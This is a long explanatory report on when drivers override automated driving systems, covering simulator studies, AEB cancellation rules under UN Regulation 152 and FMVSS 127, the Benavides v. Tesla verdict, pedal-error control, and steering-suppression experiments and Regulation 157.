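Some drivers override a correct system when there is no emergency. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, had 23 people ride in a simulated Level 3 car on a two-lane street with a speed limit of 40 km/h. A stopped vehicle blocked the lane, so the car had to overtake it in the oncoming lane. Each participant faced twelve versions of this situation, for a total of 276 encounters.

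The drivers took over in 57 of them, or 21%, by braking and taking hold of the wheel. More than half of these interventions came while the car was still approaching the stopped vehicle. The rate depended strongly on the oncoming traffic:

| Oncoming traffic | What the system did | Drivers who took over |
|---|---|---|
| None nearby | Overtook without stopping | 8 of 92 (9%) |
| Vehicles close together | Stopped and waited for a gap | 15 of 92 (16%) |
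| One vehicle in the distance | Stopped and waited for a gap | 34 of 92 (37%) |

The system would have handled the situation without the driver. Muslim and colleagues had designed it to handle all twelve situations, and it completed the other 219 overtakes itself. When a distant vehicle was approaching, the gap was about 266 metres. The system treated this as too short to overtake at low speed, so it waited. If the driver had done nothing, the only consequence would have been a delay.

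The participants didn't know this. The researchers had told them only that the car would not issue a takeover request and that they could intervene if they wanted to. Some doubted that the car had detected the distant vehicle, and some complained that the display didn't show it. The car would also have given no warning if it had missed the vehicle, so their suspicion was reasonable even though it was wrong.

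These overrides were unnecessary, but they don't seem to have been dangerous. The drivers generally moved sideways faster than the system did, but their sideways acceleration stayed within the range that Muslim and colleagues consider normal for safe overtaking at low speed. Muslim and colleagues also conclude that the drivers wanted to do the same overtake themselves because the system's way of doing it felt unsafe, not because they wanted to attempt a manoeuvre the system had classified as unsafe.

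The 21% may not apply to ordinary drivers. All 23 participants worked as researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, and 22 were men. After each drive, they had to say whether they had wanted to take control, which may have encouraged some to do so the next time. In another 108 drives, they said they had wanted to intervene but hadn't, so they disagreed with the car more often than they overrode it.

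### How often, and how badly?

Drivers intervene most often when a manoeuvre ends with the car at a standstill. *Do you trust me?* cites a simulator study by Karakaya and Bengler (2021) in which over half of the drivers intervened during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, attributes such interventions mainly to drivers preferring a different manoeuvre.

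| Experiment | Manoeuvre | How often drivers chose to intervene | What happened when they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do you trust me?* | Mild braking or swerve, test track | 2 of 34 drivers | Both stopped safely |
| Becker and colleagues | Hard braking, simulator | 15.7% to 25.5% of cases | Some collisions |
| Muslim and colleagues | Overtaking a stopped vehicle, simulator | 57 of 276 drives | Normal sideways acceleration |
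| Homma and colleagues, second report | Emergency swerve, simulator | "Many" drivers | Risk tended to rise at high sideways force |

No single intervention rate fits all of these situations. Drivers in the simulators intervened more often than those on the test track, but the manoeuvres, instructions and participants also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. People may also feel freer to experiment in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them.

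The evidence that overriding a correct system makes the outcome worse is clearer than the evidence of how much worse. Overrides are most dangerous when the car is near the limit of its grip or has another vehicle beside it, and the Roche experiments give good reason to expect drivers to brake and steer too hard. This evidence does not establish how often ordinary owners crash after overriding a correct emergency manoeuvre.

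Multiplying an average intervention rate by an average crash risk could also be misleading, because drivers may be most likely to intervene when intervening is most dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all manoeuvres are mild and half are violent. Drivers interrupt 5% of the mild ones, and 2% of those interruptions cause a crash. They interrupt 25% of the violent ones, and 20% of those interruptions cause a crash. The true rate is then about 26 crashes per 1,000 manoeuvres, but multiplying the averages, 15% and 11%, gives fewer than 17. A sound estimate would need the intervention rate and the crash risk for the same kind of manoeuvre.

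## Should pressing the accelerator cancel automatic braking?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is meant to help drivers who haven't reacted to a hazard, so it often starts while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. The car then has conflicting commands to brake and to accelerate. The driver may have seen that the road is empty and want the braking to stop. But they may also be looking at a phone and not have moved their foot, or be trying to brake and pressing the wrong pedal.

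The depth and timing of the press give some clues to the driver's reason.

| What the driver is doing | What the sensor probably shows | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting false braking | A new or deeper press just after the braking starts | Stop braking |
| Not paying attention | A steady press that began before the braking | Keep braking |
| Pressing the wrong pedal | A sudden, very deep press | Keep braking and cut the power |

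A steady press is fairly easy to recognise, since the software can compare the pedal's position before and after the braking starts. Hard braking can also push an idle foot forward, so a small increase isn't good evidence of intent. It's much harder to tell a driver who is deliberately overriding the braking from one who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake. A driver who confuses the pedals will probably press harder when the car doesn't slow down, so even a very forceful press may come from someone trying to stop.

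### The risk of false braking

The case for letting the accelerator cancel automatic braking is that false braking can cause a rear-end collision. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires AEB in cars and vans to command a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the front car brakes that hard because its system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes to a standstill, the other car hits it at about 16 km/h. If the front driver cancels the braking after one second and holds the remaining speed, the gap never falls below about 7 metres. If the driver cancels after two seconds, the cars still don't collide, but the gap shrinks to less than 2 metres.

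Cancelling correct braking can cause a crash or make one worse. In Regulation 152's dry-road tests, a car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h must avoid hitting it. At 60 km/h, it may hit the stationary car, but at no more than 35 km/h. A driver who cancels the braking at the start and holds 60 km/h hits with nearly three times as much energy as at 35 km/h.

Pressing the accelerator should therefore cancel automatic braking only when there is strong evidence that the braking is false. If cancelling correct braking did 20 times as much harm on average as leaving false braking alone, letting a given kind of press cancel braking would reduce harm overall only if more than 95% of those presses came during false braking. A new, firm press on an open motorway might meet that standard, but a foot that was already on the pedal wouldn't.

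Regulators have some evidence of false braking but don't reliably know how often it happens. In September 2025, France's representative told a UN working party that the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports of it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). Calculating a rate would require knowing how far cars with AEB had driven. Many drivers don't report brief, harmless braking, so the true number could be much higher. But some complaints may come from drivers who didn't see the hazard that the car correctly braked for.

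The French representative also raised a fatal crash in Paris. The representative of OICA, the carmakers' association, replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, and noted that the car in that crash was travelling at 140 km/h in a city. That speed is a good reason to doubt that the AEB rules were the main cause. But pressing the accelerator helps only if drivers know about it and do it within a second or two, and accelerating is counterintuitive when the car has just signalled an emergency.

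The working party planned a workshop for January 2026 in response to the complaints. That month, Germany and Japan proposed a group to revise Regulation 152, and the working party approved it (GlobalAutoRegs, *AEBS*, 2026).

### What the UN and US rules require

Regulation 152's 2020 text requires carmakers to let the driver interrupt emergency braking through any "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency. Its examples are using the direction indicator and a kick-down, which means pressing the accelerator to the floor. The carmaker must give the approval testers a list of the actions its car accepts.

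Requiring a deliberate action to cancel automatic braking, such as flooring the accelerator or using the direction indicator, makes sense for inattentive drivers, because simply keeping a foot on the accelerator doesn't show that the driver has noticed the emergency. It works less well for pedal errors. A driver who floors the accelerator believing it is the brake may be fully aware of the emergency, yet still cancels the braking that would have helped. The direction indicator is harder to confuse with the brake, but a startled driver is unlikely to think of using it to stop false braking.

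The regulation also requires carmakers to avoid automatic braking where the driver "would not recognise an impending collision". Taken literally, this means that whether braking counts as false depends partly on what the driver can perceive. If the sensors detect a stationary car that a van hides from the driver, the driver may see no reason to brake despite the real danger. Reducing surprising interventions is therefore not quite the same aim as preventing collisions.

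A car may have an off switch for AEB, but AEB comes back on at the next start. The switch must require at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h, so it can't help a driver whose car is braking falsely at 50 km/h. This makes the accelerator more important as a way to cancel the braking.

The equivalent U.S. rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, requires AEB on all new light vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. The table compares FMVSS 127 with the 2020 UN text.

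| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work for a vehicle ahead | 10 to 60 km/h | Above 10 and below 145 km/h |
| Required result in tests | No collision with a stationary car at up to 40 km/h; a slower impact above that | No collision in any test, at speeds up to 100 km/h |
| Switching AEB off | Allows a protected off switch | Bans a control whose sole purpose is to switch AEB off |
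| False braking | The maker must show that the design avoids it in listed scenarios | Two tests for false activation |

Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to allow a switch that turns off automatic emergency braking (AEB), and the agency refused in November 2024. The ban on such switches doesn't cover the accelerator, since turning off AEB isn't the pedal's sole purpose. A carmaker could therefore let a firm press of the accelerator cancel the braking, provided the car still passes the tests.

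Toyota also warned in its petition that a car with a misaligned sensor may brake for things that aren't in its path if the AEB can't switch itself off. NHTSA confirmed that the system may reduce its own performance or shut down when it detects a malfunction, as long as it warns the driver. The driver still needs an override for undetected faults.

The US rule may change before it takes effect. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, and in March 2026 the Department of Transportation said it was preparing a proposal to amend the rule. The September 2029 deadline still applied at that point.

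### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign and went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph, then hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

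McGee overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed by pressing the accelerator. Doing this doesn't switch Autopilot off, so a driver can be setting the speed while still expecting the system to respond to what is ahead. McGee appears to have been pressing the pedal steadily while not paying attention, rather than correcting something the car had done wrong.

The crash is a less clear example of a driver cancelling emergency braking. Benavides's family and Angulo, who sued Tesla, argued that the car should have had automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. If it had no such braking, McGee had nothing to cancel, and ignoring the accelerator would not by itself have made the car stop for the SUV.

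According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs considered three missing technologies to be defects: automatic braking, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and geofencing, which would have prevented Autopilot from working on that road. The law firm WSHB explains that the car checked attention mainly by measuring torque on the steering wheel. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's marketing gave drivers a false impression of what Autopilot could do.

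Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that the car wasn't defective. The Chamber of Commerce and three other groups added that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that ordinary drivers who are steering and accelerating wouldn't expect the car to take back control. Under Florida law, whether a product is defective depends on the technical knowledge available when it was made, so a feature that became common later doesn't prove that a 2019 car was defective.

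The groups also warn that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more phantom braking and might lead to rear-end collisions. This is a serious objection, because parked cars line many roads and a car that braked for every one would be dangerous. But it doesn't apply to the other two technologies, a camera that detects a distracted driver and a geofence, because neither has to make the car brake suddenly.

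The argument for geofencing depends on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Keeping Autopilot off that road might have saved Benavides if McGee bent down for his phone because he trusted Autopilot to stop, but not if he would have done so in any car. The plaintiffs maintain on appeal that he was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

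Florida courts decide whether a design is defective by considering whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or by weighing its risks against its benefits and the available alternatives. The judge let the jury consider both tests. Before the trial, she had dismissed claims that this particular car was badly made and that Tesla had negligently misled the plaintiffs.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The judgment against Tesla was about $243 million, including $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under Florida law, punitive damages require evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. WSHB reports that the judge found enough evidence in Tesla's marketing and in testimony about its design choices and warnings to let the jury decide.

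Later that month, Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). She refused in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

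The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, predicts that the verdict will lead carmakers to drop useful safety features for fear of being sued. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which supports the other side, argues that liability gives carmakers a reason to build safer products, as Curley reported in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Both groups have an interest in the outcome, and both effects could occur at once. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026), so it could change.

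### Blame after an override

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

McGee only partly fits this description. He could have watched the road or lifted his foot at any time, and looking for a phone at 62 mph is dangerous in any car. A better example would be a driver whose car brakes for a shadow on a motorway. According to the owner's manual, a firm press of the accelerator cancels the braking, but the driver doesn't remember this in the second or two when it would help. A lorry hits the car from behind, and the carmaker points out that the driver could have overridden the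 system.

Suppose there are 100 such incidents and drivers cancel the braking in time in 5 of them. The override has prevented at most 5 collisions, yet the carmaker can argue in the other 95 that the driver could have cancelled the braking. The override makes the car slightly safer, so removing it would be a mistake, but its existence is very little evidence that drivers had a realistic chance to prevent the crash.

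This shift in blame can be expensive for drivers because of how courts divide fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. If McGee had been the injured person suing Tesla, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from recovering any damages in most states, even though the car's design was a third to blame.

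Putting all the blame on a driver who overrides the system would weaken the carmaker's financial reason to improve the design. Holding drivers responsible can still make sense, since it gives them a reason to pay attention. In *Benavides*, the jury held Tesla responsible along with the driver, McGee, even though McGee was pressing the accelerator. His ability to override the system didn't completely protect Tesla from liability, at least when the people harmed were bystanders.

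The 33% comes from how the jury divided the fault for one crash, and it doesn't mean that a better design would have prevented a third of similar crashes. To find out whether an override makes a car safer, engineers would have to compare crashes in cars with and without it.

Blame is particularly unhelpful when the driver has pressed the wrong pedal. The threat of a penalty can persuade someone to put down a phone, but it does little to stop a driver who believes they are braking.

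### Cars that refuse a mistaken press

Some cars can reduce or ignore an accelerator press that appears to be a mistake. UN Regulation 175 sets approval rules for these systems under the name Acceleration Control for Pedal Error. It came into force on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

The systems use sensors to detect objects in front of and behind the car, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. If the driver suddenly presses the accelerator with an object close by, the car may warn the driver, cut the power, brake, or hold itself still after stopping. EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, an explainer for electric-car buyers, notes that some systems work in only one direction, and that systems differ in how well they detect walls, vehicles, pedestrians and narrow objects. A system that detects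 objects only in front of the car wouldn't help a driver who reverses out of a parking space into a person.

Cutting the power may not be enough to prevent a crash. Suppose a car is standing 1.5 metres from a shop window when the driver floors the accelerator, and the car accelerates at 4 metres per second squared. It reaches the window in less than 0.9 seconds, at about 12 km/h, probably before the driver notices the mistake. If the system cuts the power after 0.2 seconds, the car is moving at only 3 km/h, but on level ground it may still roll into the window. If the system also brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car stops within about 7 centimetres.

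Ordinary AEB isn't a good substitute. Regulation 152 requires it to work only from 10 km/h, and the car in this example would already have moved about a metre by then. A kick-down may also cancel the AEB. When Japan proposed UN work on pedal errors, Sweden's expert asked whether the AEB rules could cover them instead, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) records that in September 2025 Germany proposed work on AEB in connection with pedal errors. AEB could cover these errors only if it no longer treated every kick-down as a deliberate override.

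The car can use its surroundings to judge whether the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake. A driver facing a wall two metres away has almost no reason to floor it. Suppose drivers there do so by mistake ten times for every time they do it on purpose, so that any one press has a 91% chance of being a mistake. On a clear motorway slip road, where drivers routinely accelerate hard, there might be one mistake for every 100,000 deliberate presses, so the same pedal reading would almost certainly be deliberate.

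A car can therefore block acceleration from a hard press near a standstill if an obstacle is close ahead, but let a hard press cancel braking at motorway speed if the evidence for an obstacle is weak. On a city street, a sudden press could come from a driver who has recognised a false alarm or from one who has hit the wrong pedal. A compromise might be to release some of the braking without adding power. The first driver would lose less speed, and the second wouldn't accelerate towards a pedestrian. This would still weaken correct braking, so it makes sense only when the sensor evidence is uncertain.

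Ignoring the accelerator can also be dangerous. If a car is trapped on a railway crossing by a lowered barrier and a train is approaching, the driver may have to push through the barrier, but the system could detect it as an obstacle and cut the power. The system could also mistake a snowbank or tall grass for a wall and prevent the driver from getting out of the way of another vehicle.

A designer could let the driver cancel the braking with a deliberate pedal action, but holding the accelerator down for longer is poor evidence of intent because people who mistake it for the brake also hold it down. Lifting the foot and pressing again would be better evidence, though a panicking driver might pump the accelerator thinking it's the brake. Government experts recognised the conflict early on. Germany's expert said such systems needed regulation because they could override the driver, and France's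 asked about false positives.

UN News reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal, but the systems may still be useful in younger people's cars. If older drivers made up a fifth of all drivers, they would make two-thirds of the errors at that rate, and younger drivers would make the other third.

The same difference in age makes the benefit harder to measure. If the people who choose cars with pedal-error control make three times as many errors as other drivers, and the system prevents half of the resulting crashes, their cars will still have 1.5 times as many of these crashes as cars without it. A simple comparison would make a useful system look harmful. Researchers would need to compare drivers of similar ages who drive in similar places, and count the times the system blocked a press that the driver intended.

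Research continued after the regulation took effect. The March 2026 documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* include a list of research questions, a Korean analysis of pedal-error cases, and a scenario for a driving-simulator experiment proposed by carmakers and their suppliers. A simulator could show how drivers react when the car doesn't respond to the accelerator, but pedal errors are so rare that an experiment may have to provoke them.

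### Driver error or vehicle fault?

In a 2012 proposal, NHTSA used "unintended acceleration" for any acceleration that the driver didn't purposely cause. This includes pedal errors, but also cases in which a floor mat traps the accelerator. A count of unintended acceleration incidents therefore doesn't show how often drivers pressed the wrong pedal.

A trapped accelerator needs a different solution. NHTSA proposed that pressing the brake should override the accelerator, so a driver whose pedal was stuck could still stop the car. This wouldn't help a driver who pressed only the accelerator. Pedal-error control might help in both situations if an obstacle were nearby, but it might do nothing for a driver with a trapped pedal on an open road.

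Investigators often can't tell from a driver's account whether the driver pressed the wrong pedal or the brakes failed. Someone who pressed the accelerator by mistake will honestly remember pressing the brake, and so will someone whose brakes failed. Carmakers have a financial reason to blame the driver, while drivers facing a lawsuit or prosecution have a reason to blame the car.

South Korea's expert told the UN working party that data from event recorders, which store a car's speed and control inputs around a crash, showed pedal errors there too. These records are better evidence than memory, but they rely on the car's sensors and don't directly observe the driver's foot. If an accelerator sensor were faulty, the recorder could store a full press that never happened.

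The brake signal can help show whether a driver who reports braking pressed the accelerator by mistake. If the driver had pressed the brake, a separate brake sensor should normally have detected it. A record of full acceleration and no braking is therefore strong evidence of a pedal error, unless the two sensors failed together or shared a faulty component. A camera pointed at the pedals would provide more independent evidence.

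If investigators mainly examined crashes in which the driver blamed the car, even reliable records wouldn't show what share of sudden accelerations result from pedal errors. That sample may leave out drivers who admit that they pressed the wrong pedal. Estimating the share would require a representative set of sudden accelerations, including those in which nobody disputed the cause.

The cause of unintended acceleration affects which safeguards are worth building. If nearly all cases are pedal errors, blocking implausible accelerator presses could prevent many of them. If electronic faults cause a substantial share, the system that cuts the power must not depend on the component that failed.

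## Should the vehicle ever weaken or ignore the driver's steering?

A car that blocks an accelerator press in front of a wall usually stays where it is, whereas one that ignores the steering wheel at speed keeps following the software's path, and the driver can do little except brake. But a driver who turns into an occupied lane, or whose arms lock during a necessary swerve, can cause a crash that the system would have avoided.

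Some designs use input suppression, in which the system weakens or ignores driver input that it classifies as dangerous. Experiments suggest that this prevents most collisions when the system is right but leaves drivers almost unable to correct it when it is wrong.

### From a firmer wheel to a disconnected one

Automated steering is a control loop. Many times a second, the software compares the wheel's angle with a target angle and commands a motor torque that reduces the difference. The wheel settles where this torque, the driver's torque and the tyres' tendency to straighten cancel out:

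$$k(\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta) + \tau_{\text{driver}} - c\,\theta = 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the wheel's angle, $k$ is the motor's stiffness and $c$ is the strength of the self-centring effect.

The simulator in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* had a $c$ of 1.98 newton-metres per radian and a $k$ of either 5.96 or 18.46. If the target is half a radian (about 29 degrees) to the left and the driver wants the wheel straight, they have to apply 3 newton-metres against the weaker motor and 9.2 against the stronger one. Both are within the 9.5 newton-metres that Regulation 79 allows, so a system can comply with the regulation's limit and still be hard to overpower within a second.

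The simplest design obeys the driver by setting $k$ to zero once the driver's torque crosses the override threshold. Other designs give the driver less authority:

- **A firmer wheel.** The software has no target of its own but raises $c$ when the driver starts to turn towards a danger. If $c$ rises from 2 to 10, a turn of 0.3 radians takes 3 newton-metres instead of 0.6. The tyres still follow the wheel, so a determined driver can push through.
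- **Guiding torque.** The motor keeps pulling towards its target while the driver steers, and each can feel or measure the other's torque. Engineers call this haptic shared control.
- **Delayed deactivation.** The driver's torque crosses the threshold, but the motor keeps working until some condition holds, such as the car having passed the obstacle. The driver's torque still counts in the equation.
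- **Disconnection.** This requires steer-by-wire, in which an electronic link replaces the mechanical one. The computer normally turns the tyres in proportion to the steering wheel. During disconnection it turns them to the system's target instead, and the driver's torque has no effect on the car's path.

Reconnecting the steering wheel to the tyres also creates a problem. According to Bundeswehr University Munich, their positions no longer match, particularly if the driver has turned the wheel while it was disconnected. If the wheel is turned 40 degrees right but the tyres are at the angle that normally corresponds to 30 degrees left, reconnecting instantly would require a jump equivalent to 70 degrees of steering-wheel rotation. The software can restore the driver's steering gradually, but the driver has only partial control until it finishes.

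### The German Aerospace Center's experiments

*Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance* (Hesse, Schieben and colleagues) describes three experiments on cars that swerve by themselves in an emergency. The German Aerospace Center ran them because earlier trials had shown drivers steering against such swerves. In all three, the obstacle appeared too late for braking alone to prevent a collision. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (2015), an article on the same European project, adds that most drivers brake even when swerving would be better.

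The first experiment simulated driving at 100 km/h. The steering stayed connected, and the motor turned the wheel with up to 9.9 newton-metres of torque, starting 1.4 seconds before impact.

The second used a Volkswagen Passat converted to steer-by-wire on a test track. One group's steering stayed connected. For another group, the car ignored the steering wheel for half a second. Drivers could then regain control by steering the other way, and the car reconnected everyone's steering after 0.8 seconds.

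In the third, also in a simulator, the steering wheel stayed disconnected until the driver had turned it more than 22 degrees against the swerve. The researchers chose that angle because drivers on the test track had stayed below it when the swerve was justified and exceeded it in false alarms.

Each driver with automatic steering also experienced a false alarm, in which the car swerved left for no reason. The researchers counted the swerve as controlled if the car moved less than 0.85 metres sideways.

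| Experiment | Steering during the swerve | Collisions in the real emergency | False alarms controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 100 km/h | Connected, strong torque | 18 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Test track | Connected | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Test track | Disconnected for at least half a second | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Simulator, 100 km/h | Disconnected until the driver countersteered by 22 degrees | 5 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

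All 40 drivers without automatic steering collided. Disconnecting the driver's steering prevented 51 of 57 collisions, but none of those 57 drivers could control the car during the false alarm.

The connected group on the test track seemed to show the opposite pattern, with no collisions prevented and every false alarm controlled, but the motor barely moved the car. The average sideways movement was 0.45 metres, against 0.36 for drivers with no help. The false alarms were also easier to correct because, for safety, they took place at 30 km/h rather than 50. The first simulator experiment is a fairer test of connected steering. With a strong torque, most drivers in that experiment still collided in the emergency, and most left their lane in the false alarm.

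The 22-degree rule failed because it acted too late. All 42 drivers did regain control during the false alarm, and the car moved about a metre less than in the real emergency, so they seem to have noticed that nothing was there. But they needed about 0.7 seconds, and the car ended up about 1.8 metres to the left. If a car accelerates sideways at a constant rate $a$ for a time $t$, and the driver then steers back equally hard, the total movement is

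$$d = a\,t^2$$

The measured values give an $a$ of about 3.7 metres per second squared. Drivers would have had to regain control in less than half a second to stay within 0.85 metres. Hesse and colleagues also conclude that a 0.5-second reaction would be too slow at that speed, and they doubt whether drivers can control such a false alarm at all.

A warning through the wheel might give drivers a little more time. In the first experiment, 6 of 10 drivers controlled the false alarm after feeling two short tugs in the direction of the coming swerve, compared with 1 of 10 who heard a beep. With groups that small, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and a similar tug didn't help anyone in the third experiment.

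These experiments do not settle what the car should do when the driver brakes during the swerve. In the simulator study by Fricke and colleagues, about half of the drivers braked the first time the car steered by itself. Hesse and colleagues mention designs that treat braking as an override and designs that ignore it. Both have drawbacks, because hard braking uses grip that the swerve needs, while ignoring the brake pedal would remove the driver's last means of correcting a false swerve.

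### Three kinds of steering in one simulator

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* compared weak torque, strong torque and disconnection. Researchers from the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute, which helped fund the work, tested 48 drivers, 16 with each design, in a simulator at a fixed 60 km/h. A pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane about a second ahead, and the car swerved left.

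Each driver first faced eight obstacles that the system handled correctly. On the last drive, the system failed without warning. For half the drivers, it didn't respond to an obstacle, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there was nothing to avoid.

| Steering | Collisions when the system swerved correctly | When it didn't respond | When it swerved for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
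| Connected, weak torque | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Connected, strong torque | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Strong torque prevented most of the collisions that occurred with weak torque, but in a false swerve it was nearly as bad as disconnection. Drivers reported that they had recognised the error but found the motor too hard to overpower in time.

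The middle column suggests another drawback of disconnection. Drivers whose steering the system had bypassed in earlier emergencies said they had relied on the system, and they reacted late or not at all when it did nothing. Each group had only eight drivers, so the differences in that column could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also told all the drivers that the automation would always help, and nobody could brake, so the collision rates after a failure may be higher than they would be on a real road.

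The paper proposes adjusting the torque so that the motor resists the driver's steering strongly when the system's confidence is high and weakly when it is low. This would work well if confidence were a good guide to accuracy, but a system may have high confidence even when it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian.

### Should driver and system share control or trade it?

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) write up a debate they held in front of students over about ten years. In shared control, the driver and the system steer at the same time, while in traded control they take turns. Abbink argues for shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer tries to settle the debate.

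Abbink argues that a driver who is responsible for the car must be able to feel what the system is doing. Small torques on the wheel show where the system is heading, and the driver can correct it without switching it off. He cites a simulator experiment by Flemisch and others in which a sensor failed just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while those who had left the steering to the automation drove off the road.

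De Winter replies that such failures are rare, that shared control improves lane keeping by only a few centimetres, and that it can have side effects. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it. He mainly objects that sharing control preserves human error, and he supports this with a calculation from the Michigan collision counts. If the system acts correctly in 99% of emergencies and steers into traffic in the other 1%, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with disconnected steering, 55 with strong torque and 228 with weak torque. Disconnection would still lead to slightly fewer collisions if the system failed in a quarter of emergencies.

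The arithmetic is correct, but it counts failures as a share of emergencies. A false swerve happens when there is no emergency, so it can occur at any point in thousands of hours of ordinary driving. Compared with weak torque, disconnection in the Michigan results prevented 227 collisions per 1,000 real emergencies but added 625 per 1,000 false swerves. It would therefore reduce collisions overall only if there were fewer than about 36 false swerves for every 100 real emergencies. If a driver met one such emergency every 500,000 kilometres (an invented figure), false swerves would have to be rarer than about one every 1.4 million kilometres.

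Even that figure is uncertain, because three collisions among eight drivers are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 76%. The simulator also put oncoming traffic in the path of every false swerve. On a real road the next lane would often be empty, which favours disconnection.

Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act only at the last moment, when a human could no longer cope, and drivers don't come to depend on them. De Winter accuses him of protecting his argument by excluding the counterexamples. Abbink has a point about dependence, since few drivers count on the car to swerve around a pedestrian. But this doesn't address false swerves, when the driver would most need to feel and correct the steering.

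Petermeijer says the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how much notice the system can give. On a structured road, where the car can warn the driver early or bring itself to a safe stop, trading control works well. In a city, where the system's limits are hard to predict, he prefers sharing control, or at least keeping the driver's hands near the wheel. He also notes that drivers can find both approaches annoying. In a test-track study of cars passing close to a parked vehicle, drivers had to either switch the automation off or push against it, and they preferred pushing against it. Similarly, in George and colleagues' simulator, drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood their intentions when their torque and the system's opposed each other more often.

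The three agree on more than the debate format suggests. A car could share control in normal driving and still take over the steering for half a second in an emergency. They mention this combination but say it needs more research on how to reconcile the two sets of commands.

### What Regulation 157 permits

UNECE's Regulation 157 has separate paragraphs for a late switch-off and a suppressed input.

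Under paragraph 6.2.5.3, if the driver does something during an emergency manoeuvre that would normally switch the system off, deactivation "may be delayed until the imminent collision risk disappeared". For example, if the driver grabs the wheel while the car is braking hard for a stationary vehicle, the system may keep working until the danger has passed.

This paragraph doesn't by itself let the car ignore the driver, whose steering can still override the system while it stays active.

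Paragraph 6.3.6 goes further and allows the system to reduce or suppress the effect of an input if it has detected an imminent collision risk "due to this driver input". If the driver steers left towards a car alongside, for example, the system can keep the vehicle in its lane. A suppressed steering input doesn't switch the automation off either. The paragraph applies to "any control", so its wording would even cover weakening the driver's braking when a lorry is close behind.

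The regulation calls the risk of a collision imminent when the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, stopping at that rate takes 90 metres, so the risk of hitting a stationary obstacle becomes imminent three seconds before impact, which is long enough for an attentive driver to see if the system has detected an obstacle that isn't there.

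Both paragraphs allow these designs but don't require them. The regulation's introduction says that the driver can override the system "at any time", which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 6.3.6.

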